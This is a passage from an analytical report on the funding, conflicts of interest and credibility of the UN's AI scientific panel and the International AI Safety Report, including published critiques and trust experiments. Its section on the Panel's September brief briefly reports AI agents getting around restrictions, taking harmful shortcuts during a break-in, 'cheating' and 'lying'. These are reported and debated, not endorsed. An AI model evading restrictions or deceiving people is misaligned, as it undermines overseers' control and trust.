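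Mila, Bengio's institute, says several members of its community also contributed to the Panel's report, though the Panel's page of donors and staff does not mention Mila. They may only have given informal advice, which the Panel is free to seek. But Mila also provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, so readers of both assessments would want to know what Mila did for the Panel.

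The Omidyar donation deserves the closest look because the group also has a stake in an AI company. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic alongside the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations. The shares came from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, Omidyar Network committed $1.5 million to a combined $7.5 million purchase of just under 250,000 shares. Its own announcement gives its holding as just under 50,000 shares, which matches its one-fifth portion of the money.

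Two years later, ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reported that the value of the three foundations' stake had risen about 30-fold, although it put the original purchase at $5 million. If the 30-fold rise is right and Omidyar Network has not sold any shares, its stake is worth about $45 million. The announcement does not specify whether the Omidyar Network Fund, the Panel's donor, is the legal owner. Either way, the same philanthropic group helps pay for an assessment of AI and gains if a leading AI company does well.

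Omidyar Network also has an older link to Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair. In 2015 it invested in Rappler, the news site she co-founded, and in 2018 it donated its stake to Rappler's managers during a dispute with Philippine regulators over foreign ownership. That interest has ended, but a good declaration form would cover it.

### Company employees on the UN Panel

Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Oweke doubts that governments can protect the Panel from big technology companies while these four are members. He adds that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their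 own staff.

None of the 40 members works for OpenAI or Anthropic. But Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google had invested at least $2.5 billion in Anthropic by 2024, according to ImpactAlpha. Two of the four therefore have an indirect interest in companies whose models the Panel discusses. The General Assembly's limit of two members per affiliation keeps any single firm from dominating, but it would not prevent these indirect interests, and 20 firms with two employees each could fill the whole Panel.

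Some commercial ties are less visible than salaries. The UN biographies describe Tuka Alhanai as a founding partner of an AI services firm, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski as co-founders of companies, and Jian Wang as the founder of Alibaba Cloud. They do not mention whether any of these people still own shares.

Some members have ties to governments too. Digital Watch reports that Ukraine, which abstained in the vote, was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, but does not name the expert or describe the conflict. Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian on the Panel, works for the state-controlled bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Japan is one of the donors, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under its Cabinet Office. A rule that treated chairing a national AI body as a reason for concern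 would apply to both men.

Guterres described the members as independent of any government, company or institution. They have promised not to take instructions from any government "or other source", which includes their employers. But their employers still pay them, and employees can often guess what an employer would dislike.

Panels still have good reason to include people from companies, because much of what they need to know, such as how a firm tests a model before release, is known mainly inside firms. United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific panels draw on private-sector insight in ways that preserve their integrity and avoid conflicts of interest. The International AI Safety Report gets some of this knowledge from company reviewers, who comment on drafts but do not write them. This is safer for passages about companies' own conduct. On other topics, such as medical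 applications in Africa, an employee of a technology firm may be the best-qualified author.

### LawZero and the institutes that supply writers

LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million in donations. Zeff (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*, names four of the donors: Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause; and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

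LawZero says a later grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to over $35 million. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* noted that LawZero did not disclose the size of that grant. LawZero publishes a list of its donors, which makes it about as open as the UN Panel, which also names its donors without giving all the amounts.

Some of the same donors fund institutes whose staff help write the International AI Safety Report. The best documented is Epoch AI, which employs Anson Ho, one of the 2026 writers. Its *Support us* page lists its grants. Coefficient Giving made six, worth about $21.8 million, before the 2026 edition appeared, and three more since, worth about $26.1 million. Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025. Open Philanthropy also made grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research, which each employ a 2026 writer.

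This money is concentrated. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the list, some sums appear twice because funders also give to one another, but this would hardly change the order. Ten of the 33 writers in 2026 came from institutes devoted to AI's risks or future, and a reader would have to check nine organisations one by one to find out who paid for them.

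Risk-focused philanthropy and industry money are hard to separate. Schmidt ran Google, Gates co-founded Microsoft, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. According to the funder list, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to give $250 million in 2026 after giving nothing in 2025.

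### What members must declare

Candidates for the UN Panel had to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so. The resolution covers financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence, so both Bengio's position at LawZero and Barral's at Google DeepMind would count.

The duty to disclose conflicts of interest became firmer but less precisely worded during the negotiations. An earlier draft of the UN General Assembly resolution only encouraged candidates to disclose, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, including interests that merely looked bad. A later draft (United Nations, 2025) made disclosure compulsory but dropped those adjectives, and the final text did not restore them. The final text therefore leaves more to members' own opinion of what might affect them.

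The General Assembly also did not say whether the declarations should be published, although it required voluntary contributions to be made public. The UN presents disclosure as a safeguard of impartiality, but its page on the members has only their biographies, not their declarations. The Assembly did not decide who reviews the declarations or when a member must withdraw from a discussion, so those decisions fall to the co-chairs and any vice-chairs, who write the Panel's procedures. Bengio's position would be among the first cases.

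Tucker and colleagues compare how other international scientific bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, publishes individual members' forms in searchable databases, where anyone can check them. The World Health Organization has members disclose their interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. This protects members' privacy, but the public has to trust the committee.

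Tucker and colleagues think the UN Panel should follow the European agency, but the two bodies do very different jobs. An expert who owns shares in a drug company could profit from a single decision to approve its drug, whereas the UN Panel doesn't approve anything. The Panel does publish conclusions about named companies, as it did when it examined OpenAI's agents in September, and politicians may act on those conclusions. A short public form listing employers, paid advisory work, grants and shareholdings above some threshold, without amounts, would cover the main risks while keeping members' full finances private.

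### The argument from Umeå

Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues work at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden. They published their critique on 8 July 2026, a week after the Panel's preliminary report. They argue that the Panel says it is independent but does not show how it secures that independence from either industry or states.

They object that the Panel names its donors but does not disclose the amounts, the split between money and in-kind help, or any conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of capture, but complain that the Panel implicitly asks the public to trust its members as scientists, whereas climate scientists had to earn trust through transparency. They also find it awkward that three rich governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth pay for a body that warns about concentrated power.

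They apply the same reasoning to the Panel's evidence. The Panel warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies on developers' benchmark scores and on forecasts of how quickly AI agents will manage longer tasks. The criticism is fair. The Panel also cites Anthropic's own account of an AI-assisted espionage campaign that the company disrupted. Few outsiders could have seen the records, so the Panel had little choice of source, but it could explain how much it discounts what companies report about themselves.

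Tucker and colleagues' most pointed claim is that the Panel gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and treats the harms and inequalities of existing systems much less thoroughly. They argue that this emphasis mirrors the research of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but the Panel has published no method for choosing and ranking topics, so readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because of who sits on the Panel.

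They also think the Panel dwells on the weakness of largely untested rules when it could build on existing ones, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. They fear this could push governments towards reckless, discretionary interventions. They cite a US export-control directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, until officials reversed it.

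They propose five reforms:

1. The Panel should publish its method for assessing evidence, ranking priorities and deciding when members disagree.
2. It should publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, submitted evidence and its responses to experts' comments.
3. It should present competing scientific positions where there is no consensus, and use consistent terms for how strong the evidence is.
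4. Member states and the UN should have members' declarations and the amounts and conditions of donations published, and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when a member must step aside.
5. They should also pool or ring-fence donations so that no government's money pays for a particular output, and separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate.

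The Panel could do the first three itself. The fourth would probably do the most good for the least money, and members could publish their declarations voluntarily without waiting for it. Pooling the donations would help less than it appears to, since everyone would still know who the four donors were. Paying for the Panel from the UN's regular budget would end its reliance on those donors, but would expose it to member states that pay their dues late or not at all. In February, reporters asked Guterres why he expected the United States to pay.

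Tucker and colleagues disclose interests of their own. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and their lab has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. The editor of Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, discloses that the outlet has received money from the Omidyar Network. The UN body also had industry ties. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Tallinn and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

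### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026 the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation into the Panel's funding links, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Byline Times claims that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the large AI companies it has assessed, and names OpenAI and Anthropic in the headline. It also claims that the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

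An official who acknowledges conflicts of interest may only be confirming that some members disclosed their interests. That would be normal procedure, since the General Assembly expected members to have interests to disclose. Admitting that a member had helped to write about a company while hiding a stake in it would be far more serious.

Omidyar Network, a Panel donor, announced its own purchase of Anthropic shares, so the evidence for at least one link between a donor and Anthropic does not depend on the investigation. The purchase did not directly finance Anthropic, because the foundations bought existing shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate.

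### What would show that money changed a finding

A tie to a funder or employer makes influence possible, but showing that it happened takes evidence about a particular finding. The best evidence would be a draft that changed after a donor or employer complained, or a grant with conditions on the text. Comparing many studies gives weaker evidence. In medicine, trials sponsored by manufacturers report favourable results more often than other trials, so funding can bias research on average even when nobody can prove that a particular trial is wrong. There are too few AI assessments for this method, but an organiser could give the same studies to two small groups, one with ties to companies and one without, and compare their summaries.

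A tie to a company is weak evidence of bias on its own, because the report might have said the same thing without it. For example, the Panel's executive summary praises AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold and employs Barral, but almost any panel asked for an example of AI helping science would have chosen AlphaFold.

The direction of the bias can also be unclear. Omidyar Network's shares might give it a reason to want reassuring findings about AI, or alarming ones that lead to strict rules and help a company known for safety. Since the shares fit either result, they can't explain why a report reached one rather than the other. Critics of the preliminary report also disagree about which way it leans. Tucker and colleagues think it focuses too much on catastrophic risk, while McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration,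 But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, thinks it assumes that AI should spread quickly through private investment. Salvaggio thinks the Panel leaves developers out.

Donors also choose people who already agree with them. Bengio was warning about catastrophe two years before LawZero existed, so its donors cannot have given him the idea. For the same reason, it would be wrong to conclude that EU grants led the Umeå researchers to recommend the EU's AI Act, or that they want more coverage of existing harms because their lab studies responsible AI.

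Funders' choices can distort a whole field even if they corrupt nobody. If a few funders pay for most of the work on loss of control, people who doubt the danger will have fewer jobs in which to study it, and an assessment will have less sceptical research to cite. Oweke similarly complains that industry money favours commercial applications over research on AI's effects on society. Individual authors' declarations of interest would not reveal either problem.

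The table applies one test to ties of both kinds.

| Tie | What the interest might favour | What the text contains | What would be stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms' employees on the UN Panel | Mild treatment of developers | Warnings about concentrated power, but a definition of AI that leaves developers out | Records showing that these members wrote or defended the definition |
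| Omidyar Network's Anthropic shares | Unclear | Use of Anthropic's own evidence | Kinder treatment of Anthropic than of rivals with similar records |
| LawZero's donors | Emphasis on loss of control | A first thematic brief on that subject, after a real incident | Records showing that Bengio pressed for it when most members wanted another topic |
| Funders of the risk institutes | Emphasis on loss of control | A section on it in 2026, but caution about extinction | Institute writers citing fellow grantees more than other experts do |

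No evidence of the kind listed in the last column has yet emerged for any of the four ties, and much of it would be in records that neither body publishes. A recusal rule would not require that evidence. Barral could leave any passage about Google's products to others, and Bengio could step aside when the Panel assesses the kind of AI that LawZero is building. Both could keep their seats and take part in everything else.

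## How authorship affects credibility with each camp

Readers may distrust an assessment because of who wrote it, even if no donor, employer or chair changed the text. Researchers have tested how much this happens in experiments on climate change and a US presidential election. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on an AI assessment, so the evidence on the two AI bodies comes from written statements by critics, supporters and governments.

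### Experiments on scientists who take sides

*Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) tested whether people recognise an expert by his credentials or by his opinions. About 1,500 American adults read about a fictional author with a doctorate from one elite university and a professorship at another. Some read a passage in which he called climate change an established danger, and others read one in which he said it was too early to tell. All participants then judged whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

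In one experiment, participants read one of two versions of a scientist's view on a danger, with his degrees the same in both. When he said the danger was established, people with individualistic values were about 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to accept him as an expert. When he said it was too early to tell, the egalitarians were about 50 points less likely to accept him. Participants divided in similar ways over experts on nuclear waste and on carrying concealed handguns.

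John Kotcher and colleagues tested the effect of advocacy itself in *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?* (2017), an experiment run in the summer of 2014 with 1,235 Americans. Participants read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, as one of the researchers explained in The Conversation. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos, a magazine for earth scientists.

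Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson's credibility fell only when he supported building new nuclear power plants, and not when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one other specific recommendation. Kotcher concluded in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate without harming their credibility.

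This is reassuring for Bengio, but one post by a stranger is much milder advocacy than three years of open letters and interviews. If the six groups were equal in size, about 200 people read each post, so the experiment could also easily have missed a drop in credibility of less than a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) found a much larger effect. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump for US president. The following summer Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults and analysed the 3,885 who preferred one of the two men. Half of the participants read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

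Reading about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden lowered Trump supporters' trust that the journal is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and their trust that it gives unbiased opinions by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. Participants, surveyed while the Delta variant was spreading, could also ask for articles on vaccine effectiveness against new COVID-19 variants from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. In the control group, 37.1 per cent of Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s article. Reading about the endorsement cut that by 14.2 percentage points, more than a third.

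The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations on the same two questions. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the drop for *Nature* itself. Their beliefs about climate change did not measurably change, and the endorsement had little or no effect on what people thought of Biden or Trump.

Zhang suggests that the two results differ because Kotcher tested scientists' advocacy for a policy, while Zhang tested advocacy for a candidate. All three experiments are consistent with people minding advocacy mainly when it puts a scientist on the opposing side of a dispute they already care about.

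The two studies also point to different causes of distrust. When Kahan and colleagues varied only a scientist's conclusion, people's opinion of him changed. Zhang varied only what readers knew about *Nature*'s politics and found that this changed their opinion of its science. If most distrust of AI assessments comes from their conclusions, a new chair who reached the same findings would soon lose the same readers' trust.

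### Whether the results apply to AI

Public trust in scientists is fairly high. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to take a larger part in society and policymaking. The survey reached 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023, according to the accompanying data paper, *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*. The results suggest that much of the world would not object to a scientist who speaks up on policy. But the survey asked about scientists in general and did not track trust over time, so it cannot show what happens to trust in a particular scientist who campaigns.

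*How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* begins by criticising the assumption that all scientific occupations are the same. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative but less politicized than general and climate science* (2025), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, but their views of AI scientists were less divided along party lines. Their main worry was that AI science has unintended consequences.

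People with that worry may find a chair who warns about AI more credible than one who dismisses the danger. Because the party divide is weaker, Kahan's 70-point gap is probably too large an estimate for AI, at least for now. The camps are not political parties, and most of the public doesn't belong to any of them.

Bengio's advocacy falls somewhere between the two kinds. He signs policy letters in his own name, as Wilson might have done, but some of what he supports, such as a prohibition on superintelligence, is contested enough to resemble Wilson's post on nuclear power. As chair, he also lends his reputation to an official body, and Zhang's result suggests that distrust of one source can spread to others who did nothing to cause it. Bengio's colleagues on the writing team could therefore lose some credibility because of letters they never signed.

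Zhang also asked people beforehand whether they thought *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who considered it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This supports telling readers about a chair's opinions at the start. AI researchers already know what Bengio thinks, but an official who relies on the 2026 edition and only later learns of his 20 per cent estimate of catastrophe may feel misled. A paragraph on the chair's public positions would be easy to add next to his foreword. The evidence is indirect, since Zhang measured people's expectations and did not assign them. Those who expected the endorsement may have already distrusted *Nature* and had less trust to lose.

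The largest gap is between the public and expert readers. All three experiments used ordinary Americans, who had little to go on except a biography or a message. An economist reading about AI and jobs can look up the references and may know the people who wrote them, so the chair's name should matter less to her. But she may also have built her career on one answer, which gives her more reason than most people to find fault with the other. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Most ministers are probably closer to the public than to the economist, since they depend on a summary and newspaper coverage.

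### What readers believe about the authors

The list of authors can affect credibility only through what people believe about it, and published descriptions are often wrong. Ali, writing for the Princeton school where several contributors work, called the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report "a recently released U.K. government report". A column on the Paris summit in Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, describes that edition as "signed by more than 150 experts". It lists 96 contributors, and none of them had to endorse it. Osman (2026) writes in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* that more than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, three times the real number, though the edition's own press release made the same claim.

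Someone who thinks 150 experts signed the report, which had 33 writers, will overestimate how much agreement is behind it, and someone who thinks the British government wrote it will underestimate the writers' independence. Recruiting writers carefully will do little to make the report seem neutral unless its organisers also describe them accurately.

Headlines create a similar problem for the UN Panel. On 1 July 2026 The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, ran a Reuters story on the Panel's preliminary report under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. In September it ran an AFP story headlined *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Someone who saw only the headlines could conclude that the Panel had changed its mind.

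At an event in New York on 21 September, the day the Panel published its brief on loss of control, AFP asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, the Google DeepMind executive on the Panel, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said that people talk about AI risk either as killer robots or as something that hardly matters, and that the truth is more nuanced. Bengio wanted a clear line between what scientists know and what they can only plausibly extrapolate, on which experts disagree. He added that the trouble with shouting is that opponents can do it just as loudly.

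Two days later the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported the same remarks and said in its headline that UN experts had refuted AI "doomsday" talk. Nobody quoted in the story had refuted anything, and the story included Bengio's point that experts still disagree. The newspaper added that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, puts the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero per cent. Huang was responding to warnings from AI researchers, not to either assessment, but the story makes him and the Panel look like allies.

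Bengio's remark is also in tension with his own warning in May that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. A charitable reader would conclude that he distinguishes what he knows from what he extrapolates, and says which is which. Someone who already distrusts him might think he tones down his views when he speaks for the UN.

### People who stress catastrophic risk

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought the Paris summit should at least have addressed the security concerns raised in the 2025 edition, according to the Deccan Herald column. His institute had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he did not need the report to persuade him. He valued it as a document to show governments.

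Osman, who writes about digital equity and used to test models for Anthropic, is harder to assign to a camp. She calls the 2026 edition "the scientific consensus" and argues that its authors are not radicals, because their careers depend on AI advancing responsibly. Her own work covers harm to Muslims, immigrants and people in African countries, including wrongful identification by facial recognition. She does not complain that the 2026 edition has no section on bias, but she is angry at the US government for declining to back the report.

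Both endorse the evidence and neither discusses Bengio's opinions, as Kahan's experiment would predict for readers who already agree. Their praise is therefore weak evidence of whether the assessment would persuade anyone else.

### Risk sceptics

Kapoor's response is still the most informative from a sceptic, because he helped write the 2025 edition and praised it for showing where people with very different opinions agree. Taking part makes him a sympathetic judge, but he also knows how the team treated objections. Narayanan and Varoquaux are among the senior advisers, but that doesn't show that they approve.

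LeCun's best-known arguments are about the technology and the recent security incidents, and Gebru's were a reply to the 2023 open letter. Any account of what either would say about the two reports would be a guess.

### Fairness-focused ethics scholars

The longest published criticism of the UN Panel's September brief comes from the Umeå researchers who had questioned the Panel's independence in July. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to almost everything about the brief. They ask why the Panel began with this break-in, and why it treated it as a problem of AI agents at all. In their opinion, it was an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent.

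They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any norms, harmful shortcuts become the logical choice. They criticise sentences that blame the software, such as one saying that "agent activity" caused a program called Artifactory to fail. They also think the Panel spends too little time on legal liability. The brief calls liability an established way to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity, then lists difficulties, such as losses that are hard to trace to a cause or too large for one firm to cover.

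Tucker and colleagues also criticise language that attributes minds to machines. The Panel explains that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from companies' deliberate choices about training, testing and deployment. But the critics found passages that go further, including one in which agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. They also object to the word "lying", linking to a post on Bengio's blog.

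The objection is strong when applied to the passage about sacrifice, which infers a motive from text the agents produced. It is weaker as a general argument, because investigators can see from a computer's logs that an agent got around a restriction, whatever it wrote about its reasons. Tucker and colleagues also treat it as settled that such systems have no intentions, although philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what would count as an intention.

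The Panel's note about corporate choices partly addresses Salvaggio's July complaint that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, though the members may not have read him. The note did not win over critics with similar concerns. Tucker and colleagues read it as an attempt to pre-empt the charge of anthropomorphism while carrying on as before.

Tucker and colleagues also object to the passage on extinction, where the Panel writes that some experts find such outcomes plausible, that others think them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. They call this a "presumed neutral position" that still serves to justify concern about the models, when corporate liability would be reason enough to act. A risk sceptic might welcome the balance, but it cannot satisfy people who think extinction is the wrong thing to argue about.

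Their case for different priorities overlaps with Bengio's more than either side's language suggests. In his February interview with Transformer, he worried that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies and that politicians could use it to tighten their hold on power. He thought the media and the public paid too little attention to such questions. A scholar who knows Bengio only for his warnings about extinction would not expect him to share these concerns. The edition of the report he was promoting contained little about them and had dropped its section on market concentration.

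### Critics outside the three camps

The most direct criticism of the chair, Bengio, concerns his overlapping roles rather than how dangerous he thinks AI is. Kahl (2026) examines these roles in *One Expert, Many Seats*. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition. The first reason it gave was the "unique relationship" with Bengio as the report's chair. He also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which funds AI alignment research, and leads a LawZero project that the programme supports.

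Kahl accepts that officials may have managed each role properly. He objects that nobody has shown that anyone checks how the roles fit together, and he cites two answers in the House of Lords as the point where the public record stops. Mila supplies part of the report's secretariat, so a payment to it is unsurprising in itself. Kahl's objection would apply even if the report were perfectly balanced, so rewording the report could not answer it. A short published account of who reviewed the combination of roles would answer it.

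The Ahmed investigation for Byline Times also concerns the UN Panel's links to donors. The National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, comes from another political direction. It recommends that the Panel's publications reflect "divergent perspectives" instead of presenting the majority's view. It would let the Panel offer policy options without dictating outcomes, which is more than the Panel's mandate permits.

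The Umeå researchers, who admire the EU's AI Act, also asked the Panel in July to show where its members disagree. Because this reform appeals both to them and to American small-government campaigners, it would probably improve the Panel's standing with more people than a new co-chair would.

The table sorts the main published responses by topic. Someone's absence from it does not imply approval, because they may have responded elsewhere or not at all.

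| Respondent | Camp | Role in the assessment | Concerns | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Catastrophic risk | None | Evidence | A reason for governments to act |
| Osman | Catastrophic risk and fairness | None | Authors, evidence | Praise for both |
| Kapoor | Risk sceptic | Writer | Authors | Praise for their range of opinion |
| Nelson | Fairness-focused | Senior adviser | Scope | Wants more on social cohesion and democracy |
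| Salvaggio | Fairness-focused | None | Chair, scope | Definition of AI leaves developers out |
| Tucker and colleagues | Fairness-focused | None | Authors, scope, evidence | Undisclosed interests, wrong framing, reliance on developers' data |
| Seoighe | None stated | Government nominee | Scope | Too negative, too little on human rights |
| Kahl | None stated | None | Chair | Overlapping roles that nobody reviews together |
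| Ahmed | None stated | None | Authors | Links to donors |

Four of the six critics object to the scope or framing, and two object to the chair. Of those two, only Salvaggio connects his complaint to Bengio's views on existential risk. Given Bengio's reputation, one might expect more published critics to suspect that those views bias the text. There may be so few because the published assessments are more cautious than he is, but people who dismissed the reports as soon as they saw his name also had little reason to write a review.

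### Governments

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the UN Panel's members on 12 February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative cited sovereignty and called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* identifies her as Lauren Lovelace and quotes her saying that AI governance is "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She also criticised how the UN chose the members, but the UN's account does not show her objecting to any of them by name.

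Ukraine supported the Panel and joined an EU statement welcoming it, but abstained because of Russia's nominee. In the UN's account, Ukraine's representative did not name him but described a manager at a leading state-owned bank, which fits Neznamov.

Paraguay voted against and Tunisia abstained, and the UN's account gives no reason for either. Another 72 of the 193 member states did not vote, which does not show whether they trusted the members.

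Governments that supported the Panel set conditions too. The British representative said people would use its reports only if they trusted its independence, rigour and ability to reflect diverse perspectives. He asked the members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish them. Mexico praised the Panel's "solid balance" of disciplines and regions. China wanted the Panel to give priority to building countries' capacity in AI.

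The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although it had been among the nominating countries the year before. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions. The Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for an explanation, so the government's reasons are unknown. Osman infers that it wanted to avoid any constraint on AI companies. She also credits Bengio with calling the move "largely symbolic", but the phrase was the journalist's. Bengio said only that wider agreement around the world would be better.

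American officials engaged to some extent with the UN Panel's work. Brookings, a US think tank, reports that a White House adviser spoke at the Geneva meeting where the Panel presented its preliminary report. The adviser emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

Some praise comes from officials whose roles made it expected. Guterres, who created the Panel's shortlist, told reporters that leaders could no longer claim to lack the science, according to Mila, Bengio's institute. The British minister for AI welcomed the 2026 edition in the press release announcing it.

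### Three explanations for the same facts

A reader who rejects an assessment may distrust its authors, dislike its conclusions, or object to international bodies writing such reports at all. The published responses include a fairly clear case of each. Ukraine objected to one member, but not to the Panel itself or, at that stage, to any finding. Lovelace's main complaint was that the UN should not be working in the field, which would apply to any 40 members. Tucker and colleagues want a scientific panel but object to this one's conclusion about the break-in.

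In most cases it is less clear whether distrust of the authors leads to distrust of the conclusions or the reverse. Tucker and colleagues criticised the Panel's funding and procedures in July and its account of the break-in in October, which suggests that distrust of the authors came first. But their July article also complained that the Panel gave catastrophic risk too much prominence. They may have examined the funding more closely because they disliked the emphasis, as Kahan's results suggest people often do, though their criticisms could be right either way.

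The American decisions are also hard to explain by a single cause. Bengio chaired both the edition that the United States joined and the one it did not, so his role as chair cannot alone explain the change. In her statement, Lovelace objected both to the UN's role and to how it chose the members, and nobody outside her government knows which mattered more. Her February speech cannot explain the decision on the International AI Safety Report, since that is not a UN project.

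Contributors' approval is just as hard to interpret. Kapoor might have praised the 2025 edition because it was fair, because it included his own section, or because only people who already expected to be treated well agreed to contribute. His view would be unrepresentative of sceptics in general only in the last two cases.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

The natural way to test whether a chair affects credibility is to show people the same text under different chairs' names and see whether their opinion of it changes. Only Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report, so naming anyone else would deceive participants, and experts would notice. But Bengio and Ressa co-chair the UN Panel, so researchers could truthfully name either one. One group could read that a passage comes from a panel co-chaired by Bengio, a second that it comes from a panel co-chaired by Ressa,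 and a third could see no names.

The experiment would vary two more things. Half the participants would read that the UN had appointed the panel, and half would read only that it consists of 40 scientists. The passage would have two versions, both using findings the Panel has published. One would be mainly about what agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, and the other mainly about the uncertainty and disagreement over severe loss of control. Each person would see one of the 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2), and their answers would count in all three comparisons.

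Participants would first state their view of catastrophic risk and which harms deserve priority, so that the researcher could place them in a camp before showing them anything. They would then rate the passage for expertise and impartiality. Zhang's request for articles suggests a further step, in which participants choose whether to open the full brief, a different body's report on the same subject, or neither. Reading choices are harder to fake than ratings.

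| Explanation | What should change the ratings | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the authors | The name of the co-chair | Paired chairs who disagree, published declarations of interest |
| Dislike of the conclusions | The version of the passage, with opposite effects in different camps | Rival interpretations in print, each with its evidence |
| Rejection of international bodies | The mention of the UN | National academies that review the same evidence for their own governments |

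More than one explanation could be true at once. If sceptics marked down the alarming passage only when it carried Bengio's name, his role as chair would be driving away readers whom the evidence might have reached. If they marked it down equally under Ressa's name, replacing him with someone who shares his alarm, as she does, would gain nothing with them. That result would not show how readers would respond to a sceptical chair. Researchers could partly test this with the International AI Safety Report by telling some readers that Bengio chaired it and others that Narayanan was a senior adviser, while stating clearly that advisers do not necessarily endorse the text.

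The main obstacle is finding enough experts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each:

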